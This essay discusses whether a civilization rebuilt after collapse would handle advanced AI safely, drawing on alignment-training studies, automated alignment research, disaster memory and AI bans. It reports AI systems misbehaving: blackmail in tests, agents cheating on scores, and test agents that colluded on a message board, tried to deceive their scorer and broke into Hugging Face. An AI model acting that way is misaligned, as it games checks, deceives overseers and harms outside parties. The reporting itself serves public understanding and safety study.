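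About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar scenarios had surprisingly little effect, reducing the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1 percent.

They got the same result with only 3 million tokens of examples in which a user had an ethical problem and the AI, facing no temptation itself, gave thoughtful advice. The largest set of temptation scenarios had 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the test had mostly taught a model to pass that test.

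In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

A rebuilt society could use a good deal of this. Three million tokens is a little over two million words, or about twenty long books, so a team of careful writers could produce a similar set by hand in a year or so. They would need to know that quality was essential. Claude wrote the original examples and then revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of 1 percent. This detail is in print, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers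 may find that undocumented details matter too. The problem of tacit knowledge therefore already affects companies that can ask Anthropic directly.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to shape a model's behaviour by training it on documents about AI, between its initial training and its reasoning training. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. One possible reason for the conflict is that the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment was itself meant to make the model less harmful, so it was unlikely to undo the earlier training. A future reader who found only one of these reports would misjudge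 how reliable the method is.

In December 2026, Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey says that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also worries that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less effective way to detect problems, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Reading that reasoning is one of the easiest safety techniques to explain to a later society, but it might be much less useful for the models that society eventually built.

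Surviving alignment knowledge would probably help most with AI up to about the level reached before the collapse. Beyond that, a rebuilt society would have to do new research, though it would know what had already failed.

### Could old models do the research?

If AI models survived along with papers, they might be able to do some of that research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a test of this with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten known faults of AI models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents read the literature, devised training methods and tried them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights.

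Each trial took about half an hour on a single chip. The agents had up to 48 hours to raise the model's scores on three to five tests of the fault without reducing its general ability. They weren't allowed to see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on another test the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

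Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

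Agents can also make progress on more basic problems if their results can be clearly scored. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In 800 combined hours of work, costing about $18,000, the agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap between training with weak supervision and training on correct answers.

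Survivors with a salvaged server and a strong open model might be able to run experiments of this size. They would also need to have kept more than one test for each fault, because Chen and colleagues found that agents working towards a single test produced methods that did not generalize. Someone planning an archive might therefore give the tests priority over many of the papers.

Research is much harder to automate when its results can't be scored reliably. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AIs doing research could convince people that a dangerous system was safe through honest mistakes, without trying to deceive anyone. A forum post with the same title and argument explains that many pieces of evidence could be wrong together because the agents that produced them share weights and training data. A rebuilt society might have only one or two good models, which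 would make it especially vulnerable to these shared errors. If the same model did the research and checked it, the check would be worth very little.

People would find it hard to check AI agents' alignment research themselves. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact where agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, and researchers who read the records often misunderstood what had happened. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful because AI agents could do a huge amount of experimental work on better ways to check AI research, although someone still has to recognise which approaches are promising.

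*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that models often misunderstood the spirit of a task when researchers used scores as stand-ins for the alignment questions they cared about. A model that misunderstands the purpose of one experiment may also be a poor judge of which experiments are worth doing.

Surviving models would therefore be most useful to a society that still had a few people with good research judgement. Those people could choose the problems and tests, and leave most of the experiments to the models. Without such people, survivors might do a lot of research but have little idea which results to trust.

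### Archives and havens

A 2022 forum post proposed preparing for a collapse by storing alignment research and protecting some of the people who do it. The author hoped that a collapse might delay AI development for decades or centuries while theoretical work on alignment continued.

The archive would start from a collection of all alignment research that volunteers were already compiling. No storage medium was ideal, so the plan was to use several. Paper might last 500 years or more in good conditions, and people could read it without equipment. Compact discs would be convenient for researchers with working computers, but might last only about fifty years. The Arctic World Archive offered storage for more than 1,000 years, and a durable tape might last from 200 to over 2,000 years. Microsoft's Project Silica promised more than 10,000 years, but survivors would need advanced technology to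 read it. People around the world would receive small grants to hide "alignment backup kits" in safe places. Some kits would hold only work from before the collapse, while others would include the means to add to it.

Paper is practical for preserving research but not model weights. Ten thousand twenty-page papers would fill 200,000 pages, or a few hundred thick volumes.

The havens were a more ambitious idea. Organisers would decide which researchers to save first, tell them how to reach a haven and, if possible, arrange transport. The havens would be far from large populations and would produce enough food to let some residents spend much of their time on research while others farmed, fished and did maintenance. Strict rules would govern who could join, because a haven that took in too many people would fail.

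If much alignment skill is tacit, havens would preserve skills that archives can't, because researchers could train apprentices, as bomb designers did. But skills fade without practice. The research imagined in the post was mainly basic theory, which needs little equipment, whereas much of today's alignment work is experimental. A haven would now need chips, spare parts and reliable electricity to maintain those skills for more than a few years.

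There is little public sign that anyone has carried out the plan. Its author offered some early funding but said the projects would need major donors to become really valuable. The author also warned that work on the havens might go unannounced even if it went well. In December 2025, a commenter on MacAskill's draft asked whether someone should print AI safety papers and store them safely, adding that this was probably a dumb idea. MacAskill thought it might be very valuable for its cost. Another commenter had made a related downloadable archive but had not updated it for a couple of years.

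Some people doubt that preservation would make much difference. One commenter found it hard to imagine a recovering civilization struggling for lack of our insights into technology or alignment. The commenter thought recovery would probably take less than a century, and that specialised hard drives and ordinary books would last that long. This is reasonable if recovery is fast, because many copies of everything would survive anyway. If recovery took millennia, most archives would be lost or unreadable, and their contents might have little to do with the AI that people eventually built.

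A printed archive of alignment research would help most if recovery took one to three centuries, because good paper would outlast unmaintained drives over that period. Ordinary libraries would preserve plenty of general computer science, and probably some books about how to build AI, but very little of the alignment research that now exists only online. Printing that research would therefore narrow the gap between safety knowledge and the ability to build AI more than printing another copy of a machine learning textbook would. The archive should also include failed experiments and clear accounts of models misbehaving. Without these, future developers with a promising new model might see no reason to look for the rest of the research.

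## Would memory of the catastrophe make people more careful?

Even a society that had lost all alignment research might be careful with AI because it remembered the collapse. The collapse might serve as a very large warning shot, a harmful event that leads people to prepare for a worse one. Putz thinks knowing that an earlier civilization had reached something like human-level AI would radically change how people governed the technology, and would plausibly make the problem easier the second time. MacAskill is not convinced that survivors would take more care, though he is unsure whether a disaster short of extinction would raise or lower the risk of later ones.

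For the collapse to serve as a warning, people would have to remember it, understand what caused it, apply the lesson to AI, and stay cautious until they could build advanced AI again. If each step had a 70 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, all four would happen only about 24 percent of the time. The true chances would vary greatly between collapses, and people who learned only part of the lesson could still be somewhat more careful.

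Remembering the catastrophe is the easiest step toward being more careful. For at least a few centuries, people living among the ruins of huge cities would hardly forget that something terrible had happened, but they could more easily forget that AI was involved.

### What survivors would blame

In the GiveWell essay, Beckstead objected that people's reactions to a disaster are too specific. Advocates of biosecurity often invoke the 1918 influenza, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons, and it isn't clear that a worse pandemic would have done more. Mindermann replied that the influenza was not a failure of global coordination, whereas most other global risks seem to depend on coordination. Countries might learn to cooperate after a disaster caused by their failure to do so. Beckstead doubted this because failures of coordination probably played a major part in many devastating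 wars, yet those wars don't seem to have made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

Climate change is a hard test because it has little in common with war. A race between hostile governments to build AI is much more like war, so people who had learned to fear arms races might well apply that lesson to AI. But people might not learn that lesson. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik mentions the founding of the United Nations after the Second World War as a possible case of "inoculation", in which a harm now prevents a greater one later, but thinks wars usually lead to more wars, as the First World War led to the Second.

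A collapse caused by AI would be the most relevant warning. MacAskill imagines a group of AIs that tries to seize control and fails, but sets off nuclear exchanges or destroys most of the electrical grid. Survivors who knew this would have direct evidence that AI was dangerous. But many would have seen only the explosions or the power cuts, and most of the evidence about the cause would be on computers that no longer worked.

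After a nuclear war, the lesson people drew would depend on why they thought it had started. In OscarD's scenario, a country attacks because it is losing the race to superintelligence. Its enemies' descendants might decide that the race had been a mistake, or that their side should have won it sooner. If the war had started over a border, people would have no particular reason to think about AI.

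A pandemic would make people afraid of germs, and of laboratories if someone had engineered the germ. That fear would extend to AI only if survivors knew an AI had helped design it. After an asteroid impact or a volcanic winter, there would be nobody to blame, and people might reasonably conclude that their ancestors had needed more technology. Memory of a natural disaster could therefore make them more eager to build AI.

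### How long caution lasts

Some of the best evidence on how long disasters affect behaviour comes from floods. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied where people founded towns and villages in what is now the Czech Republic. They measured how high 1,293 settlements stood above the nearest river or stream. Each was founded within 25 years before or 50 years after one of seven extreme floods of the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845.

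Fanta and colleagues found that in the first 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground than before. In the next 25 years, they went back to roughly the old heights, and there was no significant change in the two generations after that. The researchers conclude that caution depended on living witnesses, and that written chronicles had little effect on what ordinary people did.

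The study used the rest of the country as a control area, but people there also moved uphill after the floods, and by more. Fanta and colleagues plausibly explain that many of these floods hit much of Central Europe, but that leaves the study without a proper comparison group. Among 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones, they also found no significant overall difference between the shares built inside the zones before and after floods. People may also have remembered the danger and decided that having water every day was worth a flood every few generations.

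In the Vltava region, settlements founded after floods tended to stand higher as the centuries passed. People may have learned a lasting lesson from repeated floods, or they may just have been settling hillier land by then.

Caution can fail even when people remember the catastrophe. The Czech University of Life Sciences Prague, where the three researchers work, cites a comparison in *The Economist* with New Orleans. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the governor of Louisiana vowed that nothing like it would happen again. When Hurricane Katrina struck forty years later, engineers had still not finished the flood defences that Congress had approved after Betsy, because other things had seemed more urgent.

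Some communities heed warnings from past disasters for generations. After the tsunami of 1933, residents of the Japanese village of Aneyoshi put up a stone inscribed with a warning not to build homes below it. Their descendants obeyed, and the tsunami of 2011 stopped just short of the stone. Many other places on the same coast had old tsunami stones, but people built on the low ground anyway.

Staying cautious also has disadvantages. Viglione et al. (2014) built a mathematical model of a community beside a river. If its people forgot floods quickly and took large risks, flood damage severely limited the community's growth. If they had long memories and little trust in flood defences, they lost economic opportunities. The prospect of losing opportunities would also put pressure on a cautious civilization to take more risks with AI, and the pressure would be stronger if the opportunities were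 larger.

If caution about AI lasted only as long as caution about floods, it would protect a society that recovered within a few decades, but not one that took two centuries. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a collapse is a far greater shock than a flood. People would also give up nothing by keeping a rule against advanced AI while they had no means of building it, whereas the Bohemian settlers had to fetch water from the river, which gave them a reason to move back. The rule might survive for generations as a custom. But people would first have a reason to break it when chips became good enough to build advanced AI, and by then its defenders would know the reason for it only from books.

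Fanta and colleagues think people need a reminder about once a generation. A society that had several small accidents with AI during its recovery might therefore be more careful than one whose recovery went smoothly.

### Pandemics, bombs and reactors

MacAskill doubts that memory of the collapse would help because he doesn't think the 1918 influenza left the world better prepared for Covid-19. One commenter on his draft replied that the response to Covid-19 was probably better than it would have been without earlier major pandemics, and gave the speed of the vaccines as an example.

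Scientists produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year partly because they had already studied related viruses after the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the MERS outbreak of 2012. Those two outbreaks killed fewer than 2,000 people between them, while the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million. For the vaccines, recent experience and specialists who were still working on the problem were more useful than the memory of a much worse disaster a century earlier.

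Officials can remember a disaster for a long time and still misjudge the next threat. In 1976, American scientists found a virus among soldiers in New Jersey that seemed related to the 1918 influenza. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and stopped when some of them developed a rare paralysing illness. A rebuilt society that banned the wrong kind of computer, or raised several false alarms, might find it harder to convince people of a real danger.

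Hiroshima is a better test of the argument because everyone remembered the event, knew what had caused it and could see which technology to control. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

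In this case, memory was fresh and the lesson was clear, but neither government trusted the other enough to act on it. A rebuilt civilization could go through all four steps and still fail for the same reason. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the memory of Hiroshima may be part of the reason. But a government can own a bomb for decades without using it, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could be dangerous as soon as someone ran it.

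Fear has been more effective against nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and by 1990 the country had closed its last reactors. About twenty years later, the government was planning to build new ones, but the Fukushima accident in 2011 led to a second vote against them. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and it finished in 2023. Japan shut down all its reactors but has restarted some, and France and China kept building new ones.

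The Italian case fits the flood study quite well, since caution weakened after about a generation and another accident restored it. It is less encouraging as a model for AI, because Italy could give up reactors and buy electricity from France without weakening its defenses, while a country that gave up advanced AI might be unable to defend itself against rivals that kept it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

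AI has already produced some small warning shots. The best documented happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had given these agents hacking problems to solve in separate test environments.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned during six days at OpenAI's offices while working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, one agent concluded that it could not solve its problem legitimately and set up a message board for the others. Within about four hours, the agents had a method of cheating on every problem in the test. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer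 would fail them for cheating, so they spent days trying to deceive it. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Even with the records intact and the engineers available, people misunderstood the cause at first. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said its own investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the test answers. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, admits to starting the METR investigation with the same belief. In fact, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked. Cotra had also assumed that only a few agents were involved.

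It is harder to say why the agents were willing to behave this way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports evidence from OpenAI's investigation that the company's training may have inadvertently contributed. METR has since called for deeper investigations to try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, but survivors of a collapse would probably have none.

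They might also have heard of few earlier incidents. According to Xinhua, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 cases, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The incident changed OpenAI's behaviour, at least for a while. Seetharaman reported for Reuters in August that the company had paused model testing for two weeks, was adding AI systems to monitor its agents, and still had its largest planned training run on hold. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, Anthropic revealed in late July that three of its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

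People in the industry drew very different lessons. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI progress. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists other proposals from the same week. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued for open models because they help defenders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for compulsory safety tests, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to give as many people as possible access to superintelligence. The shock did not make these people agree, and a larger one might not either.

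Politicians and lawyers responded quickly. The Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) announced a subpoena in August, after joining other states in a letter demanding answers from OpenAI. In September, two members of Congress introduced a bill to set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). California sued in November, asking a court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

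This is a fairly strong reaction to an incident in which nobody died and the agents reached five customer datasets. But most of these measures concern security, disclosure and liability, and would not directly limit how capable the next models were or stop companies and countries from racing to build them. A collapse that killed billions would presumably provoke a much stronger reaction, but people would have far less evidence about its cause and might not be able to use the lesson for a century or more.

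Cotra is unsure whether there will be another warning this clear, because future agents could be better at hiding what they did and companies could play down the problem. If Cotra is right, a rebuilt civilization could not count on small accidents to remind it of the danger once its models became very capable, so its memory of the first civilization would matter more.

### What else people would remember

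Records of the old civilization would also describe what AI had done for the people who controlled it. If they had used it to make fortunes, cure diseases or win wars, ambitious readers might want to do the same.

Hiroshima made Stalin pursue the bomb more urgently. Two weeks after the bombing, he set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet one. His spies had already told him about the American project, but a destroyed city was much better proof of what the weapon could do. A much milder example followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face indicative* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists the incident highlighted how good the company's models were at cybersecurity.

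The fear might also fade sooner than the ambition to rebuild AI. Fear seems to depend largely on people who lived through the disaster, and nobody makes money by keeping it alive, while the incentive to recover old knowledge about AI would grow as the technology came within reach. Fear would then be weakest relative to ambition just before the civilization developed advanced AI again.

Even lasting fear could make AI development less careful if some people felt it more than others. The most worried scientists might refuse to work on AI, leaving it to those who thought the old stories were exaggerated. Likewise, if cautious countries stayed out, the first to build superintelligence would be a less cautious one.

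### Could a ban hold?

If fear were strong and widespread enough, people might ban advanced AI. MacAskill calls this a "Butlerian backlash", after the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. In his scenario, the backlash comes before the collapse and helps cause it. Humanity survives the arrival of human-level AI with several close calls, and a religious or ideological movement then gets advanced AI banned. Birth rates keep falling, key industries close, and by 2400 perhaps a few hundred million people live in societies that can no longer make advanced chips. The population eventually grows again, and people have to face AI a second time.

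One commenter doubted the part about birth rates, since groups that had more children would tend to replace those that had fewer. But the scenario still illustrates how a ban can last for centuries and only postpone the problem. p2 would apply only once the ban ended, because there would be no second run before then. A permanent ban might avoid that risk altogether, but it would itself be an existential catastrophe if it also prevented most of what humanity could have become.

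A rebuilt civilization would find a ban on advanced AI easiest to adopt early, when nobody could break it. The ban would also be fairly easy to enforce while the world had only one or two factories making advanced chips, since inspectors could watch them. Enforcement would become harder as factories spread and people learned to train powerful models with less computation. Meanwhile, doctors, engineers and generals would want better computers for their work.

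Rival states would also have to trust each other. At a US Senate hearing on the Hugging Face incident, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research said, "These are our warning shots." Senator Joni Ernst replied to the idea of stopping, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senator Ruben Gallego doubted this, because a government that strictly controls the internet was unlikely to let rogue agents operate freely. Gallego's point is a good one, but a government might strictly control AI at home while still trying to build the world's most powerful system.

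A long ban on advanced AI would be hard to maintain. Suppose ten states could build it, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the ban in any year. If their decisions were independent, the ban would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century (0.999^1,000) and a 5 percent chance of lasting three centuries. With a single world government and the same annual risk, it would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century. Good inspections could make cheating rarer, but one discovered violation might lead all the other states to abandon the ban at once.

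Past bans on weapons have had mixed results. After the horrors of gas in the First World War, many countries signed a treaty in 1925 against using it. The main armies in Europe did not use it on the battlefield in the Second World War, but they kept large stocks, and each knew that the others could retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not respond in kind. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. Beckstead notes in the GiveWell essay that the programme employed tens of thousands of researchers. A secret AI project might be easier to find than a germ laboratory, at least while it needed a huge number of chips and a power station to run them.

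The end of a ban could be especially dangerous. Whoever broke it would probably be working in secret and in a hurry, and would have little alignment research to use if nobody had been allowed to build models worth studying. A narrower ban might avoid this by limiting only the largest training runs and letting researchers study smaller models in public. More people would then know enough about building AI to break the ban, but more would also understand why breaking it was dangerous.

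## Would the rebuilt society's values and institutions be better or worse for AI?

Much about how a rebuilt society handled advanced AI would depend on trust. A ban would hold only as long as governments trusted each other, and rivals who fear each other may skip safety tests to get ahead. Engineers who find a dangerous fault need to be free to report it, and someone with the authority to stop the project has to be willing to do so.

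Institutions also affect who controls the finished systems. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that whichever company or government built superintelligence first might become something like a world government. Its leaders would decide whose orders the superintelligence followed, which might soon do almost all the world's work. Unless those leaders chose to share their power, their values could shape the future indefinitely.

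The same form of government can help in one way and harm in another. A world dictatorship would have nobody to race against, but it could use superintelligence to stay in power forever. Tomasik mentions a minority view that authoritarian governments would be better at solving coordination problems and enforcing safeguards. But such governments are also good at hiding faults. In 1983, Soviet engineers testing a reactor in Lithuania found that inserting its control rods could briefly increase its power. Nobody clearly warned the operators of similar reactors, and the flaw contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl three years later. Companies in democracies may hide things too, as California accuses OpenAI of doing, but the state could investigate and sue.

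### War and the chance of compromise

In the GiveWell essay, Beckstead's worst case for AI combines less capable and thoughtful scientists, a violence-prone world and an authoritarian regime. Beckstead thought a severe catastrophe could cause these because innovative science depends on skills that teachers pass to students, and on institutions found in only a few parts of the world. If the catastrophe hit those places hardest, open societies might lose much of their power relative to authoritarian ones. Science might then stall for decades or longer, which would give an authoritarian regime time to establish itself.

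Beckstead's conditions need not occur together. The Soviet Union, for example, had superb physicists and a terrible government. Less capable scientists would be more likely to make a fatal mistake with superintelligence but less likely to succeed in building it, so violence and bad government seem more worrying than a shortage of talent.

Tomasik's argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay is mainly about violence. War makes governments hurry, take risks and spend heavily on new technology. The Manhattan Project employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 money. Rivalry then led other countries to seek the bomb. India built one after its conflict with China, and Pakistan began its own programme after losing a war to India in 1971. Tomasik expected governments to control the development of human-level AI, so he thought hostility between them would affect it directly.

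Tomasik thinks the worst effect of a race is that it prevents compromise, in which rivals agree to build AI carefully and in a way that serves all of them. Both sides should usually prefer compromise to a race. As MacAskill points out in the Forethought essay, 80 percent of an enormous pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie and a 20 percent chance of nothing. But each side must trust the other to keep the agreement, and countries that have recently been at war have little reason to do so. Tomasik guessed that a future with an AI race might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 percent worse than a cautious one, a range so wide that it mainly expresses uncertainty.

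Disaster can also bring enemies together. Tomasik cites the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, in which two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp became friendlier when they had to solve problems that affected both. Survivors of a collapse would share many problems too, but mostly with their neighbours, whereas an AI race would probably be between distant powers that had recovered separately.

A rebuilt world might not have rival powers. If only one region recovered its industry, it could develop AI slowly without worrying that anyone would overtake it. That lead might not last, though. Britain industrialised first, but the United States and Germany caught up within about a century. The first region to recover could keep its lead longer by conquering the others or denying them technology, but then its own values would matter even more.

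### Was the first draw a lucky one?

MacAskill expects p2 to be higher than p1 mainly because of regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good or bad draw to be followed by one nearer the average. He thinks the present world is more democratic than we should expect if history ran again. He also thinks a culture that had been through a catastrophe would be less cooperative, trusting and impartial, and less open to new moral ideas.

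A simple formula shows what the argument needs. Let m be the average risk across all the civilizations that might develop advanced AI, and let r measure how closely the rebuilt civilization resembles the present one, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a perfect copy. Then the best guess is

p2 = m + r(p1 − m).

MacAskill illustrates his view with a p1 of 5 percent and a p2 of 20 percent. The formula gives that p2 if m is 20 percent and r is zero, which means that nothing about the present carries over. With the same m, p2 falls to 12.5 percent if r is 0.5, and to 6.5 percent if r is 0.9, which might be reasonable for a recovery that took only a few decades. Regression should be much stronger after a recovery that took millennia.

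The formula can also make the second run safer than the first. If p1 were 40 percent, m were still 20 percent and r were 0.5, p2 would be 30 percent. Regression raises the risk if our present civilization is better than average at handling AI, and lowers it if we are worse. Nobody has seen another civilization develop AI, so there is no direct way to find out which is true. Part of the risk also comes from how hard alignment is, which would be the same for every civilization.

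MacAskill thinks the present is better than average, though he calls this "a low bar". The most prominent recent evidence against his view comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. That November, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" by about the end of 2029 (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military.

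Days later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Christiano was speaking for himself, not the board. When he joined the board, he had written that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (quoted in Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

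This is strong evidence that p1 is high, at least in the view of someone who knows the subject well. It is weaker evidence that the present is below average, because most civilizations might do even worse. But a high p1 limits how much worse the second run could be. If p1 is 5 percent, p2 could be many times higher, whereas if p1 is 50 percent, p2 can be at most twice as high.

Some of the problems Christiano described also seem avoidable. A typical civilization might secure its laboratories before building dangerous models in them. But Christiano was able to give his warning while serving on a leading company's governing body, without losing his seat or his freedom, which would have been impossible under most governments in history. He also thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, whereas a rebuilt civilization might have ten leading developers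 in ten mutually hostile countries.

*Odds of recovering values after collapse?* (Aldred, 2022) put a more general version of the question to readers. If 90 percent of people died in each of 100 worlds like ours and technology eventually recovered, in how many would people end up with better or worse values? Aldred guessed worse in 50, similar in 20 and better in 30. One reader expected values to improve in 55 worlds and decline in 45, while another expected them to decline in 69 and improve in one. A third split the worlds evenly but said they had almost no idea.

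Jack_S, the reader who favoured improvement, had heard two opposing arguments in a reading group. One was that if our values are about average for a civilization at our stage, survivors should do better than average because they would start with much of our moral progress. The other was that if we have been lucky, a rebuilt society's values should be worse. Jack_S thought the Qing, Ottoman, Soviet or Nazi empires might have dominated the modern world instead of Britain and the United States, with worse results for moral thought. David Manheim saw no reason to think our path was especially good. He argued that moral reasoning had developed over time and could do so again, and that a world led by other empires might have reached more egalitarian economic ideas much earlier. He also suspected that most modern values would survive if fewer than 99 percent of people died.

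Everyone in this debate has a motive to think well of the values they grew up with. MacAskill admits this in the comments on his draft, where he also says he doesn't think the case for worse values is very strong. Zach Stein-Perlman replied to Aldred that how well people coordinate after a collapse may vary more, in ways that affect the outcome, than what they value. This point matters more for AI risk, because two societies with admirable values can still race each other to superintelligence.

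One commenter on MacAskill's draft gave another reason to expect decline. A world government could prevent many kinds of global catastrophe, so a world that collapses is more likely to have been free and decentralised. If so, collapses would tend to destroy better-than-average societies. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a stable free world might also be less likely to collapse than one full of dictators with nuclear weapons.

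### Would democracy come back?

OscarD disputes the pessimists' claims about democracy, including Beckstead and MacAskill's worry that a catastrophe might destroy democracies in particular. A nuclear war would devastate the United States and Europe, but also Russia, China and much of the Middle East and Africa. The regions that would suffer least from the resulting nuclear winter, which include Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, are unusually democratic. They are far from the targets, surrounded by sea that keeps them warmer and provides fish, and able to grow more food than they eat.

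OscarD got this list partly by asking AI models, but some of it has better support. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found that Australia, New Zealand and Iceland were among the islands that could best feed themselves if smoke or ash blocked the sun. These countries might not stay democratic with food rationed and desperate refugees arriving by boat. New Zealand postponed its 1941 election because of the Second World War, but held it in 1943. A nuclear winter could last much longer, and no allies would be left to help restore normal life.

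A collapse might leave many separate communities, only some of them democratic. OscarD argues that the important question is which would industrialise first and come to dominate the rest. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Nations Fail* that economies grow best in the long run under inclusive institutions, which give many people a share in power. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), they and two colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 percent over 25 years.

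Tomasik quotes a summary of *Why Nations Fail*, according to which a small ruling group can also produce growth if its economy is far behind the technological frontier, because it can copy existing methods. Stalin's Soviet Union industrialised quickly this way, getting much of its equipment and expertise from the West. A rebuilding civilization with old textbooks would be copying for almost its entire recovery. Democracies might therefore have their largest economic advantage only after the leading power had caught up with the old world, around the time it could develop advanced AI. By then a dictatorship might already control the best mines, factories and weapons. Tomasik also thought technology was more inevitable than democracy, because military conflict forces societies to develop technology.

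OscarD argues that people who recovered within a few centuries might still remember democracy and want to restore it. That seems likely in places where it had worked well, but people can remember democracy without admiring it. Educated Europeans knew about Athenian democracy for centuries, and most of them took it as a warning about mob rule. If survivors blamed elected politicians for the war, their grandchildren might do the same.

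To see how often democracy arises without an example to copy, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilizations and score each for how democratic it was and how closely it was connected to earlier democracies. Democracy seemed to have arisen independently about four times, in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois of North America and in Tlaxcala in Mexico. OscarD expected fewer, having known only of Athens, and concludes that if more than a few dozen independent societies emerged after a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements.

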